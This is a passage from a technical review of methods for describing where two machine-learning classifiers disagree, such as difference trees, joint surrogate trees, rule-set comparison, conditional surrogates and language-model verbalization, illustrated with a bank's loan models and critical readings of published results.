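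Suppose the two models disagree on 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the rules flag 150 applicants, including 90 of those 200. Precision is 60% and recall is 45%. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, is 0.51.

These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. A difference model that flags everybody has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the disagreement rate, here 20%. One that flags half the applicants at random has the same precision and a recall of 50%. Useful rules therefore need a precision well above the disagreement rate. Accuracy can't replace these measures, because a model that flags nobody is 80% accurate.

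### DeltaXplainer

Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, developed a direct-tree method called DeltaXplainer to show how a model changes when its developers retrain it. It has four steps:

1. Pool the two models' training data.
2. Run both models on every case, and label the case 1 if their predictions differ and 0 if they match.
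3. Fit a decision tree to these labels. The user sets the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf, and the depth is unlimited.
4. Turn each leaf that predicts disagreement into a rule, and merge conditions on the same feature. "Over 20, over 30 and at most 50" becomes "between 30 and 50".

The rules never overlap, because every case ends in exactly one leaf. They do not show which model approves and which rejects, because the label 1 covers both kinds of disagreement. The bank could fix this by using three labels: "agree", "only A approves" and "only B approves".

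To test the method, Rida and colleagues took 10,000 cases from a dataset, trained a random forest on the first part, altered the second part, and trained another forest on both parts together. They altered the data by adding random noise or a constant to some features, or by permuting feature values. The table shows averages over ten runs on electricity price data. The disagreement rates are approximate, worked out from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

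| Alteration | Disagreement rate | Precision | Recall | Rules, leaves of at least 1% of cases | Rules, no minimum leaf size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2 | 62 |
| Permutation | 46% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30 | 550 |
| Shift | 12% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 | 45 |

(Precision and recall are for leaves of at least 1% of cases.)

DeltaXplainer worked well after a shift, which concentrated the disagreements in a few regions. After a permutation, it needed 30 rules to reach a precision of 0.57, only slightly better than the 0.46 that comes from flagging everybody. The noise result is harder to judge. The two rules had a precision of 0.52, ten times the disagreement rate, so they identified unusual regions, but they missed three-quarters of the disagreements. The tree's overall accuracy under noise was 95%, about the same as always predicting agreement.

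Larger leaves give fewer and broader rules. After a shift, raising the minimum leaf size from one case to 1% of cases cut the number of rules from 45 to 7.5 with almost no loss of precision or recall. Under noise, the same change raised precision from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered recall from 0.39 to 0.25. If the minimum is too large, no rules can appear. A leaf predicts disagreement only if the models disagree on more than half of its cases, so its share of the data must be less than twice the disagreement rate. With a rate of 5%, no leaf with 10% of the data can predict disagreement, and Rida and colleagues got no rules at that setting. A bank whose models rarely disagree could lower the threshold and flag leaves where, say, the models disagree on 30% of applicants.

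The paper's example rules also show a risk of pooling data without checking it. On synthetic loan data, DeltaXplainer returned four rules for applicants with salaries above about $170,825. One of these rules applied only to people over 109 years old, and another only to people over 129. The shift had created applicants who could not exist, though the rules were correct that the two models' predictions differed for them. The bank should check that each rule covers people who might apply.

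### The joint surrogate tree

Haldar and colleagues designed the joint tree to show disagreements in the context of both models' logic. An ordinary tree algorithm picks the feature $j$ and threshold $t$ whose split leaves the least impurity. Write $H(j,t;y)$ for the impurity that remains after a split, averaged over the branches in proportion to their size, with $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the two models' predictions. The joint tree picks the split that minimises the sum

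$$H(j,t;y_A) + H(j,t;y_B).$$

At each point, the algorithm also has to decide whether the two surrogates should continue to share splits. Let $I_{AB}$ be the smallest possible value of this sum, and $I_A$ and $I_B$ the smallest impurities when each model has its own best split. The general condition for parting is

$$I_A + I_B \le \alpha\, I_{AB}.$$

Two separately chosen splits never do worse in total than one shared split, so the condition always holds at $\alpha = 1$ and produces two separate trees. Smaller values of $\alpha$ favour sharing. In most of their experiments, Haldar and colleagues used a simpler condition that strongly favours sharing. The surrogates separate only when $I_A = 0$ or $I_B = 0$, meaning that at most one more split would sort one model's answers perfectly. They then grow independently until they reach pure leaves or the depth limit.

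Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, 60% have a high income, half have a settled job and half are 25 or over, with no correlation between these features. Model A approves high earners with a settled job. Model B approves high earners aged 25 or over. The table uses the impurity measure $1 - \sum_y p_y^2$ from the discussion of extracted trees. Haldar and colleagues use entropy, a similar measure.

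| First split | Impurity left for A | Impurity left for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Job | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Age | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Separate trees would start with job for A and age for B. The joint tree starts with income, which has the lowest sum. No single split sorts either model's answers perfectly, so the surrogates share this one. Both models reject all 400 low earners, and nothing remains to split there. Among the 600 high earners, a split on job sorts A's answers perfectly, so the surrogates part:

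- A's surrogate approves applicants with a settled job and rejects those with a new one.
- B's surrogate approves applicants aged 25 or over and rejects younger ones.

The bank pairs each leaf of A's branch with each leaf of B's branch and keeps the pairs that overlap and have different answers, to find where the models disagree. Two regions remain, each with 150 applicants. Only A approves high earners under 25 with a settled job, and only B approves high earners aged 25 or over with a new job. The tree also shows that both models require a high income, which the bank might not notice from the two rules.

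Separate trees would produce the same two regions in this case because they match the models exactly. Real surrogates are approximate, and small mismatches between them multiply. In an example with diabetes data, Haldar and colleagues fitted separate trees to a logistic regression and a random forest. Both trees split first on blood glucose, one at 133.5 and the other at 129.5. People between the two values go down different branches, even if the models make the same prediction for them. The joint tree split at 127.5 for both models, and ended with seven points where the models' branches separate and nine difference rules.

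The direct tree does worse on the small case. Among high earners, the models disagree on half of those with a settled job, half of those with a new one, and half of each age group. Splitting on job or age alone therefore doesn't reduce impurity, although splitting on both would separate the disagreements perfectly. A tree algorithm that stops when no single split helps will stop here, and the bank will have to flag either all 600 high earners or none. Two simple models can disagree in a complicated pattern, which gives surrogates an advantage.

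The difference between two models can also be simpler than either model. If A and B were elaborate neural networks that differed only for applicants under 25, a direct tree could express the difference in one split. The surrogates would first have to reproduce all the logic the networks share, and any errors in doing so could appear as false disagreements.

### How the three designs performed

Haldar and colleagues tested the designs on 13 public datasets. They trained models on each dataset and chose the pair with the largest gap in accuracy and the pair with the smallest, for 26 pairs in total. They limited all the trees to six levels of splits.

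Separate trees produced 337 rules on average and joint trees produced 21. Precision was about the same, but the joint trees' recall was 23% lower on average, and separate trees had the higher recall for 22 of the 26 pairs. The joint tree therefore gives up some of the disagreements in exchange for a list that a person could read. These are some of the results, with precision, recall and the number of rules in that order:

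| Dataset and accuracy gap | Disagreement rate | Separate trees | Joint tree | Direct tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, largest | 20% | 0.96, 0.88, 70 | 0.96, 0.88, 18 | 0.96, 0.88, 18 |
| Census income, smallest | 8% | 0.45, 0.29, 155 | 0.46, 0.16, 17 | 0.61, 0.11, 13 |
| Eye movements, largest | 56% | 0.65, 0.66, 1,054 | 0.60, 0.71, 36 | 0.61, 0.90, 20 |
| Home-equity credit, smallest | 17% | 0.30, 0.19, 234 | 0.25, 0.06, 15 | 0.16, 0.01, 9 |
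| Waveforms, smallest | 11% | 0.17, 0.32, 725 | 0.10, 0.02, 9 | 0.21, 0.04, 11 |

The excellent results in the first row are probably due to an unusually easy pair of models. One was a neural network with an accuracy of 74.5%, on data where 74.7% of people belong to the lower income class. A small tree matched this network on nearly 100% of cases, so the network probably predicted the same class for almost everyone. Finding the disagreements would then mean finding the people whom the other model puts in the higher class.

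The bank's models are equally accurate, so the pairs with the smallest accuracy gap are a better guide to what it can expect. The joint tree's average F1 score was 0.36 for those pairs and 0.57 for the pairs with the largest gap. For the home-equity pair, flagging everyone would give an F1 score of 0.29, which is higher than any of the three designs achieved. On the waveform data, the joint tree's precision was 0.10, no better than flagging cases at random.

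The waveform result also confirms that fidelity is a poor guide to how well surrogates capture a difference. Moving from separate trees to a joint tree slightly raised fidelity to both models, from 78.0% to 78.7% for one and from 83.9% to 84.5% for the other, but recall fell from 0.32 to 0.02.

Haldar and colleagues report that the joint tree improved the F1 score by 90% on average over the direct tree, but the median gain is only about 6%. The average is misleading because it is an average of percentage changes, and some of the direct tree's scores were close to zero. For one home-equity pair, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.19, a gain of 533%. Three such pairs account for about four-fifths of the sum of the percentage gains. The average also leaves out a pair for which the direct tree scored zero, because the percentage gain would be infinite. For the same datasets, the average F1 score was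 0.49 for the joint tree and 0.43 for the direct tree. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.043, which is not significant after correction for the four comparisons that Haldar and colleagues made.

A larger test in the same paper gives better evidence that the joint tree has a modest advantage over the direct tree. The joint tree had the higher F1 score for 62 of 90 pairs of models, and the direct tree's score was 14% lower on average. This difference was statistically significant, but the p-value overstates the evidence because many of the pairs shared a model and so were not independent. Separate trees scored about 20% higher than the joint tree on average.

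The disagreement rate affects which design works best. For pairs that disagreed on more than half of the cases, the direct tree mostly did better than the surrogates. For pairs that rarely disagreed, shallow direct trees often found nothing, for the same reason that DeltaXplainer produced no rules with large leaves. Surrogates can flag a region even if the models disagree about only a minority of the people in it. If A approves 55% of a group and B approves 45%, surrogates with a single leaf for that group will give opposite answers for the whole group, although the models may disagree about as few as 10% of its members. This helps surrogates find rare disagreements but also lowers their precision.

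Haldar and colleagues offer a refinement step for users who want fewer false alarms. If a leaf contributes to a difference region and the target model's predictions there are mixed, the step splits that leaf again. One round raised precision by 11% on average and increased the number of rules from 21 to 29. Allowing the whole tree another level instead gave 41 rules and lower precision. Refinement also lowered recall by 15%, so it suits a bank that wants to investigate a few clear disagreements more than one that needs to find them all.

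As evidence that the joint tree preserves context, Haldar and colleagues compared the features that each design used. For two models that detect forged banknotes, the feature skewness ranked second in both models and in the joint tree, but the direct tree did not use it. If both models use skewness in the same way, the direct tree is right to leave it out, because that tree describes only their differences. People need to know about skewness if they want to understand how the models work, but not if they only want to send disputed cases for review.

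Their advertising case study shows the benefit of context more clearly. A model had overestimated how many non-homeowners would respond to an advertisement, and its developers applied a correction to make the predictions fairer. The joint tree first separated homeowners from non-homeowners. It then showed that the corrected model predicted responses from some non-homeowners outside the 25 to 34 age group whom the original model had not expected to respond. The correction had raised predictions for part of a group whose response was already overestimated. A rule about age alone would have made this problem less obvious.

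A tree can also partition inputs to show where there is agreement. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for a small number of regions in which two explanations, rather than two models, agree. The bank might find a similar list of regions where models A and B always agree useful, because the choice between them matters little for applicants in those regions.

### Grounded rule sets

In *What Changed?* (2021), Nair, Mattetti and colleagues tried a different way to align two surrogates. Their surrogates are rule sets, which predict "yes" for anyone who satisfies at least one rule. An optimisation algorithm looks for the set with the fewest errors within a limit on total length.

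Equally faithful rule sets can look unrelated, so Nair and colleagues use a method they call grounding. They fit rules to model A first, then fit rules to model B with a penalty in the objective for each of A's rules that B's surrogate drops. With 10,000 applicants and a penalty setting of 0.001, the algorithm keeps one of A's rules unless dropping it would avoid about ten errors. The order of the models matters because the method adapts B's rules to A's, whereas the joint tree treats the two models symmetrically.

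The method then pairs the rules in the two sets so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. It can measure similarity in two ways. Statistical similarity is the number of people who satisfy both rules divided by the number who satisfy at least one. Semantic similarity compares the wording, with 1 point for identical conditions, 0.5 for conditions that differ only in their value, 0.25 for those with different comparison signs, and 0 for different features. For example, nobody satisfies both "over 26 with a master's degree" and "under 26 with a master's degree", so the statistical similarity of these rules is 0, but their semantic similarity is $(0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625$.

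If $z$ is the total similarity of the paired rules, and the two sets have $m$ and $n$ rules, the overall score is $2z/(m+n)$. For a random forest and an XGBoost model trained on census income data, the score was 0.44, which Nair and colleagues interpret as low similarity. Two rules matched, and XGBoost's surrogate had four more without a counterpart. But if the forest's surrogate had only those two rules, the highest possible score was $2 \times 2/8 = 0.5$, so the matched rules were very similar. The forest's surrogate had a fidelity of only 81%, compared with 94% for XGBoost's, so the forest may well have used logic that its surrogate missed.

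Nair and colleagues also tested the method on changes they had planted in the data. They chose a rule, flipped the labels of people who satisfied it, retrained the model and checked whether the comparison identified that rule as changed. It almost always did when they flipped most of the labels and the penalty was small. With a large penalty, old rules remained after the data had stopped supporting them, so a large penalty can hide the differences the bank is looking for.

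This test did not measure how well the rules predict disagreements on individual cases. When Haldar and colleagues measured that, grounded rule sets did poorly. Recall was 1.00 in 10 of 18 comparisons, and wherever the paper reports the disagreement rate for those pairs, precision was almost equal to it, which means the rules flagged nearly every case. This still gave them the best F1 score of any method on the home-equity data, so F1 alone can mislead when disagreements are rare.

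### Turning differences between rules into sentences

Two rule-based surrogates can look different but be logically equivalent. Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Explanations of Text Classifiers as a Service*, therefore compare the logic of the rules instead of their wording. Their tool, ContrXT, fits a decision tree to each of two text classifiers, usually an old version and a retrained one. It then converts the trees into binary decision diagrams, a standard way to represent yes-or-no formulas. If the features are in the same order, equivalent formulas have identical diagrams.

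With $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the two surrogates' formulas, ContrXT computes

$$\neg s_A \wedge s_B \quad\text{and}\quad s_A \wedge \neg s_B,$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". The first formula describes inputs that only B accepts, and the second describes inputs that only A accepts. In the small case above, where A requires a high income and a settled job and B requires a high income and an age of at least 25, these formulas give the same two regions as the joint tree. Unlike DeltaXplainer's rules, they also state which model accepts the input.

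ContrXT inserts the results into prewritten sentences about the criteria that the second classifier added or dropped. For classifiers that sort online posts by topic, its output showed that the old version had used the word "keith" to recognise posts about atheism, while the retrained version used "bill". Both were names of people who had written posts. The developers should have removed such names before training, and retraining had only replaced one bad clue with another. In another example, an updated classifier for job advertisements had started classifying data scientists as systems analysts.

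ContrXT also reports the shares of added and deleted paths for each class. These shares count paths through the diagrams, not documents, so a class may appear to have changed a lot because of many paths that almost no documents follow. The tool can list real examples for a rule and count the documents it covers, which helps users judge whether a change matters.

Malandri and colleagues tested the sentences on 15 people recruited online, who chose statements that matched what they had read. They chose correctly 89% of the time, so the sentences were fairly clear, but this does not establish that the sentences were true of the classifiers. The surrogates had F1 fidelity scores between 0.76 and 0.83, and the combined errors of two such surrogates can easily exceed the difference between the models.

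*Model-contrastive explanations through symbolic reasoning* (Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tool, MERLIN, which extends the approach to tables with both numbers and categories, so the bank could apply it to loan applications. MERLIN's page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, gives an example of a sentence explaining that the second model discarded a rule about the phrase "political atheist" that had been enough for the first model to classify a post. A user can trace such a sentence to a rule and test it, which is harder with the freer descriptions that language models write in Doda and colleagues' work.

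If the surrogates differ in hundreds of ways, even clear sentences become tedious to read. *Why this and not that?* (2025) studies a related problem in logic: finding one smallest difference that is enough to separate two formulas. Such a difference would give the bank a short reason why two surrogates are not equivalent, but the bank would still need the full set of regions to know which applicants the choice affects.

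## Predicting one model from the inputs and the other model's output

All the surrogates so far predict from the features alone. As an alternative to verbalization, Doda and colleagues considered a readable model that also uses the other model's output. Their example is a logistic regression that would predict model B's decision from an applicant's features and model A's decision. This is a conditional surrogate, because its prediction for B depends on A's decision. They report no results for it, so its behaviour has to be worked out from its formula and from similar methods in statistics.

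Let $m$ be 1 if A approves the applicant and 0 if A rejects them. The formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{B approves})}{P(\text{B rejects})} = a + \mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{x} + c\,m,$$

and the surrogate predicts approval when the right-hand side is above zero.

### Where the formula copies A

A's approval adds $c$ to the log-odds. If $c$ is positive, this divides the applicants into three groups:

| Value of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{x}$ | Prediction for B if A rejects | Prediction for B if A approves |
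|---|---|---|
| Above $-a$ | approve | approve |
| Between $-a-c$ and $-a$ | reject | approve |
| Below $-a-c$ | reject | reject |

In the middle group, the surrogate copies A. In the other two, it ignores A and relies on the features.

Suppose income is the only feature, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the formula is $-1 + 2\,\text{income} + 3m$. The surrogate predicts that B approves everyone more than 0.5 standard deviations above the average income and rejects everyone more than 1 below it. If incomes follow a bell curve, about 53% of applicants fall in between, and for them the surrogate predicts the same decision as A's. It therefore predicts disagreement only for high earners whom A rejects and low earners whom A approves. If $c$ were negative, the surrogate would predict the opposite of A's decision in the middle group.

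*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) uses the same three regions for another purpose, to replace a black box with a readable model wherever the readable one is about as accurate. Its linear formula, fitted to true outcomes, decides the clear cases and leaves the rest to the black box. With a logistic loss and B's decisions in place of the outcomes, its loss function matches that of the conditional surrogate, with thresholds at $-a$ and $-a-c$. Wang and Lin also penalise the gap between the thresholds, which here equals $c$, so that the formula leaves fewer cases to the black box. *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (2019) extends the idea to $K$ classes, with one region for each class and another for the black box.

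Wang and Lin's second version uses rules instead of a linear formula. Adapted to the bank's problem, it would produce a description such as "B approves anyone who meets these conditions, rejects anyone who meets those, and otherwise does what A does". This may be easier to read than coefficients, and it can capture exceptions that depend on several features at once.

### What the coefficients mean

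If B is linear, $\mathbf{b}$ describes B alone, not the difference between the models, even though the formula includes A's decision. B's log-odds are then exactly $a_B + \mathbf{b}_B^\top\mathbf{x}$, so a least-squares fit to them returns $\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{b}_B$ and $c = 0$. The features already determine B's output, so A's decision adds nothing. The bank gets the same description of B however similar or different the two models are.

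A's decision helps when the models share some logic that a linear formula cannot express. Suppose A is a complicated neural network, and B makes the same decisions except that it rejects everyone under 25. This formula reproduces B exactly:

$$-2 + 4m - 4\,\text{under 25}.$$

An applicant approved by A gets 2 if they are 25 or over and −2 if younger, and an applicant rejected by A gets −2 or less. Here $\mathbf{b}$ does describe the difference, because $m$ accounts for everything the models have in common.

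The direction of prediction matters too. If the bank predicts A from B, B's decision doesn't help predict A's decisions for applicants under 25, because B rejects them all. The surrogate would have to reproduce the network's logic for that group from the features. The bank should therefore fit a surrogate in each direction and see which is simpler.

Even when the fit is good, reading a coefficient as the effect of one feature "with everything else held constant" can mislead. A's decision $m$ depends on the features, so raising an applicant's income may also change $m$. If higher income changes A's decision from reject to approve, the surrogate's log-odds for B rise by the income term plus $c$. The income coefficient is therefore neither B's full response to income nor, in general, the difference between B's response and A's.

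### Using A's score

If the bank has both models' log-odds, it can replace the label $m$ with A's score $f$ and fit B's score $g$ by least squares. The result connects the conditional surrogate to the separate surrogates discussed earlier, with $f = s_A + r_A$ and $g = s_B + r_B$ as before. Once the features are in the regression, the only new information in $f$ is $r_A$, which is uncorrelated with all of them. The best prediction of $g$ is therefore

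$$s_B + c\,r_A = (s_B - c\,s_A) + c f, \qquad c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_B)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_A)},$$

so the coefficients of the features are

$$\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{b}_B - c\,\mathbf{b}_A.$$

When $c = 0$, $\mathbf{b}$ describes B. When $c = 1$, $\mathbf{b}$ is the difference between the two surrogates. For other values of $c$ it is a mixture, so interpreting $\mathbf{b}$ requires knowing $c$.

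$c$ has the same sign as $C$, the correlation between residuals in the lens model equation. Adding A's score reduces the unexplained share of B's variance from $1-R_B^2$ to $(1-R_B^2)(1-C^2)$. Part of this reduction may occur because A's score carries information about features missing from the bank's data.

A conditional surrogate can even predict perfectly and still be a poor explanation. In the earlier example of a difference hidden in the residuals, the scores were $f = 3\,\text{income} + \text{income}\times\text{job}$ and $g = 3\,\text{income} - \text{income}\times\text{job}$. The separate linear surrogates were identical, but the conditional surrogate is

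$$g = 6\,\text{income} - f,$$

which is exactly right for every applicant. The coefficient of −1 on $f$ does reveal that the models' residuals are opposite. But the formula leaves out job history, the feature that the two models use in opposite ways, and a careless reader may conclude from the 6 that B depends twice as heavily on income as A does.

### Fixing A's score as an offset

Another option is to fix $c$ at 1 and estimate only the corrections to A's score:

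$$\ln\frac{P(\text{B approves})}{P(\text{B rejects})} = f(\mathbf{x}) + a + \mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{x}.$$

Statisticians call a term with a fixed coefficient of 1 an offset. If both models are logistic regressions and the bank fits this formula to B's probabilities, then $a = a_B - a_A$ and $\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{b}_B - \mathbf{b}_A$, so each fitted coefficient is B's coefficient minus A's.

Two pairs of models show how the variants differ. Income and years in the job are both measured in standard deviations, and in each pair A's log-odds are $-1 + 2\,\text{income} + 1\,\text{job}$. In the first pair, B's log-odds are 1 lower than A's for every applicant, which is the same as using a higher threshold. In the second, B gives years in the job a weight of 3 instead of 1.

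| Pair | Variant | Constant | Income | Job | Coefficient of A's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different threshold | A's label as a feature | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Different threshold | A's score as an offset | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (fixed) |
| Different job weight | A's label as a feature | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Different job weight | A's score as an offset | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 (fixed) |

The bank can read the difference between A and B directly with the offset, whereas with the label it gets B's own formula both times and has to compare it with A's.

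The offset would give the same results if A were a neural network and B were that network's score minus one point, or plus two points per unit of job history. The label would do much worse. In the threshold pair, the models disagree on applicants whom A scores between 0 and 1, but A's label is the same for a score of 0.5 as for a score of 5. The surrogate would have to identify these applicants from the features, using a linear formula that cannot reproduce the network's score.

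But the offset does not avoid the problem of hidden residuals. With least squares, it gives the same result as subtracting two linear surrogates, so it would find no difference in the example above, where the residuals were opposite.

Medical researchers use offsets to update an old risk model for new patients. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, 2017) updated a model that predicts the outcome of pregnancies not visible on ultrasound. One of their methods first recalibrates the old model, then uses its log-odds as an offset, so the new coefficients are changes from the recalibrated model. A penalty pulls these changes towards zero. They point out that without the penalty, the method gives the same predictions as refitting the model from scratch. Likewise, for two logistic models, the offset is only a convenient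 way to write the difference, unless the bank adds a penalty that favours "no difference" when the evidence is weak.

That caution can matter in small samples. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, applied a prostate cancer model to 278 men found through screening, among whom low-risk tumours were much more common than among the 409 patients used to develop it. Refitting the whole model changed two biopsy coefficients substantially, one from −0.05 to −1.74 and the other from −0.30 to 0.37. But the refitted model was not significantly better than the old one with 2.58 added to its constant ($p = 0.40$), and it showed signs of overfitting. Their procedure tests full refitting against no change, then against a new constant, then against a new constant with all the old coefficients multiplied by one number. It stops at the first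 simpler version that fits about as well. A bank with few applicants could use the same sequence to check whether B is only stricter than A before reporting that B weighs the features differently.

The multiplier matters because two models can differ in how extreme their scores are. Suppose B's log-odds are always half of A's. The two models make identical decisions at a threshold of zero, but the offset variant gives $\mathbf{b} = -0.5\,\mathbf{b}_A$, which looks like a difference in every feature. If A is nonlinear and the bank estimates $c$ freely, it gets $c = 0.5$ and $\mathbf{b} = 0$, which is correct. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* similarly explains that a multiplier below 1 means the old model's coefficients are larger than the new data require.

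### Two tests from economics

Economists have long put one model's output into a regression alongside other predictors. In *Several Tests for Model Specification in the Presence of Alternative Hypotheses*, MacKinnon and Davidson (1981) proposed tests that check a model against one or more rivals. In their J test, the analyst adds the rival's fitted values to the regression and tests whether their coefficient is zero (R Documentation, *jtest {lmtest}*). The equivalent in a conditional surrogate is to test whether $c = 0$. If $c$ is not zero, a linear formula in the features does not fully describe B, and A's output supplies some of what is missing.

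Forecast encompassing tests check whether one forecast already contains all the useful information in another. For the bank, this means testing whether $\mathbf{b} = 0$ once A's score is in the regression. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compare tests that estimate the first forecast's coefficient with an older test, due to Chong and Hendry, that fixes it at 1. The older test checks whether the second forecast can explain the first one's errors. Clements and Harvey show that the second forecast can appear useful when the first one's coefficient is fixed, even if it adds nothing when that coefficient is estimated. In their calculations, this happened with forecasts that used their information inefficiently. The halved log-odds above show the same effect.

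In both kinds of test, the target is a real outcome, such as a recession. The bank's target is another model's output, so a significant result would show that the models are related, but not that either is accurate.

### When the coefficients break down

If A and B are identical and the bank has only their decisions, $c$ grows without limit. To see why, leave out the features and suppose that both models approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, both reject 200, and each approves 100 whom the other rejects. The fitted coefficient is

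$$c = \ln\frac{600 \times 200}{100 \times 100} \approx 2.5.$$

If the models never disagree, the denominator is zero and no finite value of $c$ fits best. Statisticians call this separation. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) explains that one empty cell is enough to cause it. The coefficient therefore also becomes infinite if B never approves anyone whom A rejects, even if B rejects hundreds of people whom A approves. Software does not always warn about this and may print a large number as if it were an ordinary estimate.

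A common remedy is Firth's correction, which for a two-by-two table amounts to adding 0.5 to every cell. This makes the coefficient finite, but its size still depends partly on the number of applicants. If two identical models approve 700 applicants and reject 300, the corrected coefficient is 13.6. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, it is 18.2. Šinkovec and colleagues recommend the correction for separation that arises by chance in a small sample. With identical models, separation will remain however much data the bank collects, so it is better to report that no disagreements were found.

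As with ordinary logistic surrogates, separation occurs when B is linear and the bank has only B's decisions. Using A's score as an offset doesn't help, because the score is fixed and becomes negligible as the feature coefficients grow. The proportions of the coefficients then approach those of a rule for B instead of the difference between the models. A penalty on large coefficients keeps them finite, but it may give A's label some weight even when the label isn't needed to predict B's decisions, because the two are correlated.

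A different problem arises when A is linear and the bank includes its score with a free coefficient. The score is then an exact combination of the features, and the regression has no unique solution. For the pair with different job weights, all of these formulas give B's log-odds:

$$-1 + 2\,\text{income} + 3\,\text{job} \;=\; f + 2\,\text{job} \;=\; 2f + 1 - 2\,\text{income} + \text{job}.$$

The income coefficient is 2, 0 or −2, depending on the weight $c$ given to $f$. Fixing $c$ at 1 selects the second formula, which shows the difference between the models. If A is only nearly linear, the solution is unique but imprecise. When the features explain 99% of the variance of A's score, the standard error of $c$ is ten times what it would be if they explained none of it.

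### The same problem as predicting disagreement

With two classes, A's decision and whether B disagrees with it together determine B's decision. A conditional surrogate therefore becomes a difference model if it flags every applicant for whom its prediction of B's decision differs from A's decision. A difference model becomes a predictor of B if it reverses A's decision for everyone it flags. Either way, the converted model is right about the same applicants as the original. With more classes, predicting B's decision is harder than predicting whether B disagrees with A. If the models sort loans into four risk grades, knowing that they disagree still leaves three possible grades for B.

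Although the two problems are equivalent, a given kind of readable model may suit only one of them. For applicants A rejects, the conditional surrogate's log-odds of disagreement are $a + \mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{x}$. For applicants A approves, they are $-(a + c) - \mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{x}$, so every feature's coefficient has the opposite sign. In the income example, disagreement becomes more likely as income rises among rejected applicants and less likely as it rises among approved ones. A logistic regression that predicts disagreement from income and A's label has only one income coefficient, so it cannot represent both trends.

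The equivalence also provides a minimum standard for any conditional surrogate. The copy baseline predicts that B's output always matches A's, so its accuracy is one minus the disagreement rate. For the bank's original pair of models, this baseline is 80% accurate, although it is wrong for all 200 applicants on whom the models disagree.

If two models disagree on 20% of applicants, copying the first model's output predicts the second model's output with 80% accuracy. A conditional surrogate with 85% accuracy removes only a quarter of this baseline's errors. For a pair that disagrees on 2% of applicants, a surrogate with 85% accuracy would be far worse than copying, which would score 98%. The pairs that Doda and colleagues built disagree on 15% to 30% of cases, so copying scores between 70% and 85%. This baseline applies to their verbal method too, because the language model that tests each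 description also receives the first model's outputs.

For two classes, the accuracy of a difference model used in this way is

$$1 - d + q\,(2P - 1),$$

where $d$ is the disagreement rate, $q$ is the share of applicants flagged and $P$ is the precision. Each correct flag fixes one of the baseline's errors, and each false alarm adds a new one, so a difference model beats copying only if its precision is above 50%. The rules in the earlier example flagged 150 applicants with a precision of 60%, which raises accuracy from 80% to 83%. By contrast, the joint tree that Haldar and colleagues fitted to the home-equity pair with similar accuracies had a precision of 25%. Using it to predict one model from the other would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 83% for copying. Rules with a precision below 50% can still be useful for choosing which applications to review by hand.

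## Describing the differences between two models in words

VERBA, the method that Doda and colleagues developed, starts from the same information as a conditional surrogate but produces a description in words instead of a formula.

### How VERBA works

The bank would use the method in four steps:

1. Collect applications that neither A nor B saw in training, and put a third of them aside for testing.
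2. Run both models on the rest, and list each applicant's features next to the two predictions.
3. Give the list to a language model, the verbalizer, with the name of each feature and the meaning of each prediction, and ask for a description of how the models' decisions differ.
4. Give the description to another language model, the evaluator, with the test applicants' features and A's decisions, and ask for B's decisions. Then swap the two models and average the results.

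In the third step, Doda and colleagues ask for the numerical ranges in which the models diverge and the features that contribute most. They tell the verbalizer to avoid vague words such as "high" and "low", and not to mention individual cases, which might be confidential.

Doda and colleagues tested VERBA on three public datasets: Blood (whether a past donor will give blood again), Diabetes (whether a patient has the disease) and Car (which of four grades a car deserves). They had about 150 cases for writing each description and fewer than 80 for testing it. The models were logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks with one hidden layer. To make pairs that disagreed by a chosen amount, they multiplied a trained model's weights or thresholds by random noise. They grouped the pairs by disagreement rate (15–20%, 20–25% and 25–30%) and kept only pairs whose accuracies were within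 five percentage points of each other.

The verbalizers were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama was always the evaluator. Newer models have superseded all four, so the scores are a better guide to how the method works than to how well it would work today.

### What an accuracy of 80% means

Doda and colleagues measure the evaluator's accuracy separately on cases where the two models differ and cases where they match. For logistic regressions on the Blood data at the middle level of disagreement, Gemini's descriptions led to 64% accuracy on differing cases and 83% on matching ones. If the models disagree on 22.5% of cases, the middle of that band, 1,000 cases would divide like this:

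| | Evaluator right | Evaluator wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models differ** | 144 | 81 | 225 |
| **Models match** | 643 | 132 | 775 |
| **Total** | 787 | 213 | 1,000 |

The evaluator is correct in about 79% of cases. It would be correct in about 77.5% if it copied the first model's output, so the description helps it get 12 more cases right per 1,000.

With two classes, the evaluator predicted a difference only in the differing cases it got right and the matching cases it got wrong. It therefore predicted $144 + 132 = 276$ differences, of which 144 (52%) were real. That is more than twice the 22.5% expected from flagging cases at random, so the evaluator had useful information about where the models differ. But 52% is barely above the 50% precision needed to beat copying.

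Doda and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 0.80 instead of 0.79. This is most consistent with the other two figures if the models disagreed on about 20% of the test cases, in which case copying would also have scored about 0.80.

The table gives the other results for Gemini's descriptions at the same level of disagreement, where copying should score between 0.75 and 0.80.

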